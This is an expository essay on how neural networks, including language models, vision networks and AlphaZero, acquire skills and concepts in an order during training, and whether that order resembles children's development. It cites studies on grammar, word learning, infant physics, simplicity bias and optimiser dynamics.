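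The match also depends on how Evanson and colleagues decided that a model had learned something. For the comparison with children, they required an accuracy above 55 per cent. When they ranked all the tests by how early the models reached 90 per cent of their final accuracy, a test of agreement in simple sentences was among the last learned, and a test of long-distance questions was among the first. They suspect that this rule partly explains the order, since a model with a low final accuracy can reach 90 per cent of it early through noise.

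The models may never have learned the hardest skill. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", a model can choose the right verb by matching it to the nearest noun, "lady", without working out that the subject is "cat". This shortcut fails for "The cat of the ladies is hungry". When Evanson and colleagues looked only at sentences where the shortcut fails, the models never rose above chance on relative clauses. A larger GPT-2 trained on far more text got over 75 per cent of such sentences right, so the smaller models may have needed more data. But the researchers tested the larger model only after it had finished training, so the order in which it learned these skills is unknown.

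The models learned the skills in parallel rather than finishing one before starting the next. Evanson and colleagues divided the tests into early, middle and late groups, and 95 per cent of the tests in all three were already improving within the first 300 training steps. The skills developed at different speeds, so the models acquired them in an order but did not pass through a series of stages. The children's data can't show whether children also learn in parallel, because they show only whether each type of sentence was present in a recording.

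The frequency of each sentence type could explain much of the agreement. A model gets more practice with common sentences. In children, a rare type can seem to arrive late because a short recording may not include it. If a child who has mastered relative clauses uses one in every hundred utterances, a sample of 151 utterances has about a 22 per cent chance of containing none. Evanson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate frequency from complexity, since simple sentences are also the most common.

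### Which words come first

Vocabulary lets researchers compare hundreds of items instead of three. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, took their human data from Wordbank, a collection of parents' reports on which words their children say. A word's age of acquisition is the age at which half of the children say it.

Chang and Bergen trained four language models of different designs, including versions of GPT-2 and BERT, and tested them on 611 of these words at about 200 points over a million training steps. At each point they measured the *surprisal* of each word, averaged over places where it really occurred:

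surprisal = −log₂ P(word).

Surprisal is higher when the model assigns the word a lower probability. A word counted as learned once its surprisal had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to the model's lowest level for that word. For the word "for" in one model, random guessing gives 14.9 bits and the lowest value was 4.4, so the halfway point is 9.65. At that point the model gives "for" a probability of about 1 in 800 in places where it belongs, compared with 1 in 31,000 for random guessing and 1 in 21 at the model's best.

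They then looked at which properties of a word predict when children and models learn it:

| Property | Children | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent words | Slightly earlier | Much earlier |
| Words that occur in long sentences | Later | Later in three of the four models |
| Words with many letters | Later | Earlier |
| Words for concrete things | Earlier | No significant effect |
| Nouns, compared with verbs and adjectives | Earlier | Later in two models, no significant effect in the other two |

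Word frequency alone accounts for 91 to 94 per cent of the variation in when the models learn words, but only about 1 per cent in children. The first words that all the models learned included "the", "of" and "and", while the children's included "ball", "daddy" and "woof". "Giraffe", "popsicle" and "slipper" were among the last words the models learned.

Some of this difference comes from how learning is measured. A one-year-old has good reasons to say "no" and few to say "of", whereas a model has to predict every word in the text. The models also trained on 852 million words and word fragments from books and Wikipedia, while a child hears roughly 19 million words in the first four years. To account for the different material, Chang and Bergen calculated word frequencies separately for the models' text and for speech to children. They attribute the remaining differences largely to what children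 see, do and share with other people.

Early in training, all four models moved towards predicting each word by its overall frequency, regardless of context. They then relied on which words commonly occur next to each other, and later learned to use more of the sentence. For rare words such as "lollipop", the first step made the predictions worse than random guessing. Because models of different designs all followed this sequence, it is better evidence of stages than the grammar results. Children also notice which words tend to follow one another, but their first words are not the most common ones.

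Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025) tested whether a different measure or more childlike training data would bring models' order of word learning closer to children's in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*. They trained versions of GPT-2 on three collections of text. The smallest had 29 million words and word fragments of speech to children. The second had 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old has heard, from speech to children, other dialogue, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles. The largest had about 600 million words from books, Wikipedia and film subtitles.

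The study used nine measures of word knowledge. Some tested whether the model avoided a word where it didn't belong, and others compared its probabilities with those of a much larger model. Across the three collections, the measures gave 27 correlations with the ages at which children learn words. The strongest was 0.31, which accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation, and some were negative. The weak match in the earlier study was therefore not just a result of using surprisal.

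Models trained on the mixed collection learned words in a slightly more childlike order, on some measures, than models trained on speech to children. But the mixed collection was also more than three times as large, so we can't tell whether the amount or the type of text made the difference. Ficarra and colleagues point to work by Zhuang and colleagues in which models that learned from images as well as text progressed in a more human-like way. That would fit the idea that children learn "ball" early because they can see and hold one.

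A model trained on text also skips the first part of an infant's task. Räsänen (2026), in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*, explains that infants must find words in a continuous stream of sound that never repeats exactly. The sounds of a language are defined by the differences they make between words, and words are made up of those sounds, so he thinks children are unlikely to learn one before the other. Because the model starts with written words, its first training step doesn't clearly correspond to any age in a child.

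### Rules for stacked blocks

Infants can't explain why a block should fall, but they look longer at events that surprise them. Researchers show them a possible event and an impossible one and compare how long they look at each. With this method, the psychologist Renée Baillargeon found that infants learn four rules about whether one block will support another. At first they expect a block to stay up if it touches the other at all. Later they expect it to stay up only if it is on top, and then only if enough of it overlaps the block below. Finally, they take its shape into account.

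Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2022), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Captures How Children Learn About Physics*, gave a network a similar test. It learned to predict what would happen next in 100,000 short computer-generated videos of two blocks in a grey room. After each *epoch*, one pass through the training data, they showed it a possible and an impossible video for each rule. They measured surprise by how much the network had to revise its internal description of the scene after seeing each new frame. For each rule they then fitted a straight line to the difference in surprise between the two videos over the course of training:

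| Rule | Age at which infants use it | Slope of the network's line |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact | 3 months | 0.390 |
| Type of contact | 5 months | 0.261 |
| Amount of overlap | 6.5 months | 0.170 |
| Shape of the block | 12.5 months | 0.059 |

The slopes are in the same order as the ages, so the researchers concluded that the network learned the rules as children do. A year later, the same researchers reached the opposite conclusion in *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz, 2023). They used the same type of network, but measured surprise by how low a probability it assigned to the images themselves. They also counted how often the impossible video in a pair was the more surprising one, rather than measuring the size of the difference. The network learned three of the four rules at roughly the same rate, and its second-highest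 score was on the shape rule, which infants learn last.

The slopes in the first study may not show when the network learned each rule. Suppose it learns two rules in the same epoch, but its surprise then rises by 40 units for a block floating in mid-air and by only 10 for a block with slightly too little overlap. The first slope will be about four times as steep. The 2022 order could therefore reflect how obvious each violation was. Infants may also notice obvious violations first, but that would be a much weaker similarity than learning the rules in the same sequence.

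The 2023 study also tested a second account of development, in which children's thinking changes because their mental models become more complex. The researchers controlled complexity through the network's training objective:

error = image prediction error + β × information in the internal description.

A high β penalizes detailed descriptions, which pushes the network towards simpler ones. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained networks with different values of β and ordered them from most to least restricted, as if they were one child at different ages. This did not produce the infants' order either. The network with a β of 8 performed much like the one with a β of 1. They tested both accounts on three kinds of physical event, including collisions and objects passing behind one another, and neither account reproduced children's development.

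This rules out both accounts only for networks of this kind with this training. Infants don't learn about support from thousands of videos of two blocks, and there are other ways to make a network more complex. In 2019, Binz and Endres reported a match with children's order using networks given the right answers about which blocks were stable. Whether a network resembles infants on this task therefore seems to depend on its training and on how researchers measure its surprise.

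### Vision from cameras worn by children

A network can also learn from roughly what a child sees. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network called BabyZWM on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 children aged between about five months and five years. BabyZWM receives one frame of video and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. To do this well, it must infer how the camera and the objects have moved.

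The researchers test the network without further training by changing its input slightly and comparing its predictions. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they move a small patch of the cup and see which other parts of the picture the network predicts will move with it.

They tested four abilities throughout training. For each, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the network had made:

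progress = (score − starting level) / (best score − starting level).

On tests with two possible answers, the starting level is 50 per cent. If the best score were 90 per cent, the network would have made 80 per cent of its progress when it reached 82. The abilities reached this point at very different times:

| Ability | What the network has to work out | Share of training needed for 80% of the progress |
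|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | Which of two points is further away | 4.6% |
| Intuitive physics | What happens when a hand moves an object | 8.7% |
| Optical flow | Where each point moves between two frames | 17.4% |
| Object segmentation | Which parts of a picture belong to one object | 69.8% |

The table may not show a developmental sequence, because the dates partly reflect how demanding the tests are. Depth (first row) appears to come before optical flow (third row), even though the researchers calculate the network's depth judgements from the optical flow between the views of two side-by-side cameras. A rough estimate of movement is probably enough to tell which of two points is nearer, while the flow test requires the network to place each point accurately. Aw and colleagues warn that differences in difficulty and scoring affect the order.

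They don't claim that children develop these abilities in the same order, and they call for tests that researchers can give to both children and networks. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) aims to compare several areas of thinking in children and in models that process images and text. Even with matching tests, BabyZWM's training would miss the start of human visual development, because the youngest children in the videos were about five months old. By that age, Baillargeon's infants had already learned their first rule about blocks.

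Aw and colleagues also trained a version of the network on 132 hours of video from a single child, shown once in order from age 9 months to 30 months. It performed about as well as a version that saw the same child's videos without regard to age. So the network didn't need to follow the child's changing experience to end up with these abilities. But similar final performance doesn't show that the abilities emerged in the same order.

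The network's activations also came to predict activity in the brain's early visual areas sooner than in its later ones. However, the brain recordings came from macaques and human adults, so they don't show whether a child's brain develops in that order.

### Why matching curves don't show a shared mechanism

Some researchers are more confident about the resemblance. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes "striking parallels" between the way language models and children learn. Some of his evidence comes from experiments that asked models to speak as children of different ages. The models' language became more complex as the age they were asked to imitate rose, with a spurt between ages one and two.

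Those models had finished training, so the experiments don't show how they learned. A finished model can imitate a two-year-old because it has learned from text how two-year-olds talk, just as Maia-2 can imitate a novice when given a low rating. To study training, researchers would have to give the same instructions to checkpoints saved at different points in training.

Kendiukhov also cites research on checkpoints from model training, in which the models' internal representations first resembled those in children's brains and later those found only in adults. This research is more relevant because it follows the models through training. But he credits Chang and Bergen with finding a babbling phase followed by syntax and then meaning, while their study of word learning describes a different sequence, from the frequency of single words to the frequency of pairs and then to wider context. The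 differences they found between models and children are also evidence against a general parallel.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that even a good match between a model's learning curve and a child's is only a correlation, and doesn't show that the same mechanism produced both. A child might learn "dog" before "country" because there is a dog in the house, and a model might learn them in the same order because "dog" is more common in its text. Even if the two curves matched perfectly, taking away the dog would affect only the child, and changing the text would affect only the model.

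Every comparison also needs a rule for relating a model's output to a human response, which Shah and colleagues call a *linking hypothesis*. The grammar study treated a higher probability for the correct sentence as a stand-in for a child's use of that kind of sentence. The block studies used two measures of the network's output to represent an infant's surprise, and the two measures led to opposite conclusions. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend using several linking hypotheses where possible, because a match that holds across them is less likely to be an accident of measurement.

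They also ask researchers to change the training data, its order or the network's design, and to predict how development will change. For the grammar results, someone could train one set of models on ordinary text and another on text in which relative clauses are as common as simple sentences. If the second set still learned simple sentences first, complexity would be the better explanation, but if the order disappeared, it would have come from frequency. Marosi and Antal's experiment with replies to check makes it plausible that the order would disappear, since their networks learned the skill later when fewer examples contributed to training.

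Suitable models are becoming easier to find. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for papers for a workshop on training models with limited text, requires competition entrants to submit checkpoints so that others can study how the models learn. Its organisers also note that children don't hear the same input over and over, whereas Evanson and colleagues' models went through their text ten times. Other developers release checkpoints of much larger models. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 checkpoints from one Pythia model, 12 of them from the first 1,000 of its 143,000 training steps. Closely spaced early checkpoints matter if many skills begin to improve almost immediately, as they did in the grammar study.

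Researchers can't experiment on children's language as they can on a model's, but they can compare children who grow up with different languages. Chang and Bergen mention studies in which children learning Korean or Mandarin acquired verbs before nouns, unlike English-speaking children, although the result depends on the setting and on how researchers measure vocabulary. Models trained on speech to children in each language could show whether the same difference appears. If it did, and if it disappeared when researchers evened out the frequencies of nouns and verbs in the training data, that would be good evidence that frequency can produce the difference without sight or social contact.

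## Why optimisation could produce an order of learning without human data

Language models trained from different random seeds learned grammatical skills in a similar order, whether or not children learn them in that order. AlphaZero had no human text or games to copy, so any order in its learning must come from how networks train, from chess, or from a combination of the two. A mathematical theory of how networks train predicts when the simplest networks will learn each piece of knowledge.

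### An S-shaped curve for every pattern

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied *linear* networks, in which each layer only computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Their network had two layers of weights and learned the properties of living things. Given "canary", for example, it should output that a canary can move and fly.

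They divided the training data into patterns. A pattern links items to properties that tend to go together, such as animals to movement, and its strength s measures how much of the data it accounts for. The network starts with almost none of the pattern, and the strength it has learned by time t is

a(t) = s e^(2st/T) / (e^(2st/T) − 1 + s/a₀).

t counts passes through the training data, and a₀ is the small strength that the random starting weights give the pattern. The time constant T is 1 divided by the product of the learning rate and the number of examples. Halving the learning rate doubles T, which stretches every curve without changing the order. The formula equals a₀ at t = 0 and approaches s as t grows.

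The curve is S-shaped because the signal passes through two weights in a row. The learned strength is their product, and gradient descent corrects each weight in proportion to the size of the other. While both weights are tiny, neither changes much. As they grow they speed each other up, until there is little error left to correct. For two equal weights this gives

da/dt = 2a(s − a)/T.

Early on, a is so small that s − a is nearly s, and a grows like e^(2st/T). Because s is in the exponent, a soon becomes much larger for a strong pattern than for a weak one.

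Setting a = s/2 gives the time at which a pattern reaches half its final strength:

t = (T/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

With a₀ = 0.01, a pattern with s = 4 takes (T/8) ln 399, or about 0.75T, to reach half its final strength. A pattern with s = 1 takes (T/2) ln 99, or about 2.3T. When the strong pattern is half learned, the weak one has reached only 4 per cent of its final strength.

Whether this looks like two stages depends on the starting weights. With a₀ = 0.01, the strong pattern passes 90 per cent at 1.0T and the weak one passes 10 per cent at 1.2T, so there is hardly a pause between them. With a₀ = 0.0001, the order is the same, but those times are 1.6T and 3.5T, and almost nothing changes for a long stretch in between.

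By contrast, a network with a single layer of weights that start from zero learns half of every pattern by about 0.7T, whatever the pattern's strength. Differences in strength therefore produce an order of learning only in deeper networks.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

The theory also explains why a network might learn general categories before particular ones. A variant of an example from Saxe and colleagues uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four can grow, the two animals can move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). What all four have in common has a strength of 2.6, the difference between animals and plants has a strength of 1.7, and the difference between the canary and the salmon has a strength of 1. Broad distinctions are stronger because they involve more items and more properties, so the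 network learns them first.

The network also makes characteristic mistakes as it learns. Suppose an output of 1 means that an item has a property and 0 means that it doesn't. For "the salmon can fly", the output starts near 0 and rises to 0.25 when the network has learned only what the four items have in common. It rises to 0.5 when the network can tell animals from plants, because one of the two animals can fly. It falls to 0 only when the network separates the canary from the salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's mistaken belief that worms have bones.

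Kramnik described a similar mistake in chess, where the checkpoint from step 32,000 handled material soundly but underestimated attacks on its king. A network would play this way if it had learned that extra pieces usually win but had not learned the exceptions.

The linear theory can't test that explanation, though, because a linear network can't represent most of the exceptions. Like a probe on the raw board, it can count pieces but can't detect a check, so the formula gives no learning curve for king safety. The theory also assumes uncorrelated inputs and unchanging training data, and self-play has neither. Saxe and colleagues concede that their results "barely scratch the surface" of how people handle meaning.

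### Plateaus in other kinds of network

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extended the theory to some nonlinear networks. The error can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each location is one setting of the weights. A *saddle point* is a flat place from which some direction still leads down, like a mountain pass. Gradient descent slows near a saddle, then drops quickly towards the next one. At each saddle the network behaves as if it were smaller than it is, with one working unit, then two, and so on. A unit may be an artificial neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head, depending on the network's design. A simple solution is one that needs few units.

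The plateaus can come from differences in the strength of the patterns, as in linear networks, or from chance differences in the starting weights, as in a simplified attention network. Growth in the attention network resembles dv/dt = v², so a unit that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at time 99, when a unit that started at 0.009 has only reached 0.08. Because such a network learns in steps even if all the patterns are equally strong, a series of plateaus does not prove that the task has an order from easy to hard.

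Simulations supported these predictions. When the researchers made all the patterns equally strong, every plateau except the first disappeared in the linear network, but the attention network's plateaus only became shorter. Larger starting weights also shortened the plateaus. At intermediate sizes the plateaus were faint, yet the solutions still became more complex in roughly the same way, so an order of acquisition can persist without visible stages.

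It is uncertain how much of this applies to AlphaZero's much deeper network. Zhang, Saxe and Latham analysed the movement between saddles only in two-layer networks, though some deeper ones behaved similarly in their simulations. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes the waiting times more exactly, again for two layers. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), a proof covering the whole of training in deeper networks is an open problem. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the theory as most useful for early learning and small problems, since noise and many interacting weights blur the steps in larger problems.

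A sudden change in behaviour may not involve a saddle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a 2024 experiment by Singh and colleagues in which many attention heads developed gradually but together produced a sharp improvement. AlphaZero's rapid adoption of standard openings could have been the sum of many gradual changes.

### Simple functions first

Researchers have also found a *simplicity bias*, a tendency to fit simple functions before complicated ones, in networks too large for exact solutions. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reports that gradient descent first learns what is essentially a linear classifier. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) studies an even simpler start, in which the learner gives the same answer to every input. A chess network that began this way would first predict the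 average result for every position.

*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) explains that "simple" has several meanings in this research. It can mean a strong pattern in the data, a nearly linear function, or a function that changes slowly as its input changes. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study training as well as finished models, summarises work by Refinetti and colleagues on another kind of simplicity. Their networks first used differences between class averages, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later relations among three or more inputs.

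This version can be applied to chess. Material can be learned from averages, because winners tend to have more rooks and queens than losers. The advantage of having both bishops depends on a pair of pieces, and a check depends on at least two pieces and the squares between them. A network with this bias should therefore learn material before king safety, as AlphaZero did. But someone who already knows the result can easily find a definition of simplicity that predicts it. A bias towards simplicity also can't make a network keep a concept that doesn't help it. The bishop pair is simpler than an attack on the king, but AlphaZero's value estimate never came to depend much on Stockfish's measure of imbalance, which includes the bishop pair.

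*Position* also raises the possibility that networks favour common patterns rather than simple ones, and that common patterns in natural data just happen to be simple. The order of learning would then depend as much on the data as on the optimiser.

### A shared order across networks

In *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019), Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall tested whether different networks learn the same examples first. They trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, each starting from different random weights. At several points in training, they counted how many copies classified each image correctly. For most images, nearly all the copies were right or nearly all were wrong. If the copies had learned independently and each classified 30 per cent of the images correctly, about 8 of the 27 would have been right on a typical image. As training went on, images that nearly all the copies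 had got wrong became images that nearly all got right.

The researchers then scored each image by how early the networks learned it. Scores from two separate groups of ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was still 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and much less accurate design. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, and then others. Nonlinear networks likewise began with the examples that linear networks learned, which fits the simplicity bias.

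This agreement disappeared when networks were trained on artificial striped patches or on photographs with randomly shuffled labels. Each network then learned the examples in its own order, so gradient descent doesn't produce a shared order on every dataset.

The shared order came from the combination of networks and natural images. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, learned the same kind of photographs in an order that correlated only 0.35 with the networks' order. With better features, AdaBoost became much more accurate, but the correlation dropped to 0.05. If chess is similar, a full explanation of the order of learning will have to include both the optimiser and the game.

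Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for a shared order of skills instead of examples. They tested checkpoints of nine language models on 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them. For example, turning "run" into "running" is a simple task, and turning it into "RUNNING" is a combined task. The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. The researchers count 45 pairs, although nine models form only 36. The models learned copying first and arithmetic with several steps among the last. They usually learned the parts of a combined task before the combination.

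The scoring explains some of this. If a model gets each of two steps right 60 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the combination right only 36 per cent of the time. It will therefore pass a fixed threshold of 50 per cent on each step before it passes on the combination, even if it never learns anything specific to the combination. The shared order also appeared only when the researchers used a fixed threshold, and not when they dated each skill by when the model reached a set share of its own best score, the kind of rule that gave odd results in the grammar study.

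### Competition between skills

Training can also favour one skill at the expense of another. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a small network two unrelated tasks, each of which was to work out whether the number of 1s among certain digits was odd or even. One task came up ten times as often as the other. The network began to improve quickly on the rare task only after it had mastered the common one. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn as the common one, rather than ten times as long.

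The researchers call this the *Domino effect*, and they attribute it to competition. Some optimisers standardise the size of each update, so the skill with the largest error signal controls the direction in which most of the weights move. A simple model describes the result:

duᵢ/dt = −η pᵢuᵢ / (Σ pⱼuⱼ + N₀).

Here uᵢ is the fraction of skill i that the network has yet to learn, which falls from 1 to 0, and pᵢ is how often the skill comes up. The learning speed is η, and N₀ is the effort wasted on noise. Suppose two skills have frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, and N₀ is 0. At first, the common skill accounts for 90 per cent of the progress. By the time the network has learned 95 per cent of it, the network has also learned 28 per cent of the rare skill, which now accounts for 61 per cent of the progress.

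With plain gradient descent, the skills don't compete in this way. Each improves at its own rate, and a skill that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to learn. Even with competition, the Domino effect is clear only when the frequencies differ a lot, and mainly for the first few skills. Later skills improve more smoothly, and their learning overlaps.

A different optimiser can remove or even reverse the order. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, examined a recent optimiser called Muon. A simplified version of Muon strengthens all patterns in a linear network at the same speed, so it finishes learning the weak ones first. The time it takes to learn a pattern of strength s is proportional to √s, whereas with gradient descent it is roughly proportional to 1/s. A pattern with s = 4 therefore takes twice as long as one with s = 1, instead of about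 a quarter as long.

They also trained an image network on handwritten digits, each with a bright pixel whose position revealed the answer. With ordinary gradient descent, the network depended mainly on the shape of the digit. With Muon, it started using the pixel earlier and came to depend on it more. Hacohen and colleagues had found that networks learned in a shared order even when the optimiser changed, but their work predates the use of Muon. The optimiser can therefore affect what a network learns first, even when the data and the design stay the same.

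### From fixed data to self-play

All these experiments used data that the learner could not change, whereas in self-play the strength of a pattern can change during training.

In training AlphaZero's value estimates, the strength of a pattern depends on how often it occurs and how well it predicts the results of games. Material imbalances occur in most positions after the first captures and probably predict results from the start, whereas king safety may predict little until the program has learned to attack.

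Tian and colleagues expected their Go network to learn the game backwards, and a simple calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose the advantage changes hands with a probability r at each move. The correlation between who is ahead now and who is ahead n moves later is then

(1 − 2r)ⁿ.

If r is 5 per cent, the correlation is 0.35 over 10 moves but only 0.015 over 40. If better play reduces r to 1 per cent, the correlation over 40 moves rises to 0.45. As the program improved, it would therefore get reliable evidence about who is winning first near the end of the game and then in progressively earlier positions. For the same reason, advantages that take many moves to matter, such as a better pawn structure, would become useful late in training.

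Under the S-shaped curve, such a change in the data could produce what looks like a long plateau followed by a sudden stage, even though the concept has not become any simpler. Suppose king safety starts with a strength of only 0.1 in the data, because neither side can attack in the early games, and a₀ is again 0.01. After a time of 5T, the network has learned a strength of only 0.02. If the program then learns to attack and the strength in the data jumps to 1, king safety reaches half of its new final strength after another 1.9T.

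This could also explain why AlphaZero learned openings late, which frequency alone cannot. AlphaZero chose among first moves in chess almost evenly for a long time, presumably because they seldom decided its early games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found that the frequencies of positions in self-play games of Connect Four and Pentago follow a power law, with a few positions extremely common and most rare. The starting position is in every ordinary game of chess, so if frequency decided the order, the first move should have been among the first things AlphaZero learned.

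This account fits the known facts, but researchers have tested only parts of it in chess:

| Proposed step | Evidence from chess | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The network values material early | AlphaZero's value, averaged over three seeds | None needed |
| Material predicts early results better than king safety does | No measurement | None |
| Value estimates improve from the end of the game backwards | No measurement | Weak support from Go |
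| Better play makes new patterns useful | AlphaZero's late preference for standard openings fits, but other causes are possible | In the mouse experiment, the mix of episodes affected which stages appeared |
| A network learns rarer skills later | Replies to check, in networks that imitated people | Small networks on artificial tasks |

The most important thing missing is a comparison of material and king safety in the early games, because the account depends on it and saved games would be enough to make it.

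### Experiments to separate the optimiser from the game

Some skills require others for any learner. A chess player needs some idea of what a rook and a knight are worth to judge whether to give up a rook for a knight and an attack. A player can learn other skills, such as choosing a good opening, without that knowledge, but gains little from them. The Hex results suggest that even a prerequisite may not determine the order in which a network learns to represent concepts.

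Training new networks on fixed sets of games would show how much of the order comes from changes in AlphaZero's play. One network could train only on AlphaZero's games from around step 10,000, and another only on games from around step 100,000. If the first network never gave king safety much weight, the early games must have contained too little evidence of it. If the second learned material and king safety together, the delay in AlphaZero would have come from its poor early play. If the second still learned material much earlier, the cause would have to be simplicity, prerequisites or a difference in frequency that persists in strong games.

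Changing how often a pattern occurs would test that last possibility. For example, half of the self-play games could start from positions with equal material and one exposed king. The rules and prerequisites would stay the same, so an earlier rise in king safety would show that its usual timing depends on the training positions. Marosi and Antal's experiment with replies to check tested imitation networks in a similar way.

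A test that changes the optimiser or architecture would have to train on a fixed set of games. Otherwise, a network that learned differently would also play differently and produce different training data. A network trained with Muon might learn material and king safety at about the same time, in which case ordinary gradient descent would be responsible for their separation. If the order stayed the same with Muon, with an attention network in place of a convolutional one, and with a method that isn't a neural network, such as AdaBoost, the game would be a more reasonable explanation.

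Changing the rules of chess would directly test whether the game determines the order in which AlphaZero learns concepts. In three-check chess, a player can also win by giving check three times. Random players often give check by accident, so an exposed king should predict defeat from the start of training, while counting pieces is as simple as in ordinary chess. If AlphaZero learned about king safety first in this version, its usual order would depend on what wins games rather than on what is easiest to calculate.

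### Simple for a network, simple for a person

Even if optimisation produces a reliable order of learning, people may not share it. A convolutional network struggles with ladders in Go that a beginner can follow by eye. The networks that watched falling blocks did not reliably learn the rules in the order infants do. In Zhang, Saxe and Latham's theory, a solution is simple if a particular kind of network can express it with few units, so what is simple may differ even between two network designs.

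The prediction that simple things come first also leaves most of the order open. McGrath and colleagues followed six broad concepts in AlphaZero's value function. If the theory predicts only that material comes first, the other five can follow in 120 orders, and a random order would put material first one time in six. To predict more, the theory needs a measure of complexity that researchers choose before they look at the checkpoints. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* left open which measure is right, and Liu, Sun and colleagues still describe notions of simplicity as underspecified.

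The linear theory is more exact because it ranks patterns by a strength that anyone can calculate from the data, but its predictions change with the data. People often learn names such as "bird" before broader ones such as "animal" or narrower ones such as "robin", which doesn't fit a simple progression from broad to fine. Saxe and colleagues show that their network can also learn the middle level first if the categories at that level differ strongly enough from one another. Without a measurement of what the learner has experienced, the theory is therefore compatible with several orders, both human-like and unhuman-like.

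In chess, that would mean calculating the strength of the same six concepts in AlphaZero's early games and in games between human beginners. The two sets of games may well differ, since most beginners have heard what the pieces are worth and try to checkmate from their first game. If the concepts ranked the same in both sets, AlphaZero and a person could learn them in the same order without one copying the other. If the rankings differed, a shared order would need another explanation, such as prerequisites in the game or beginners' lessons.
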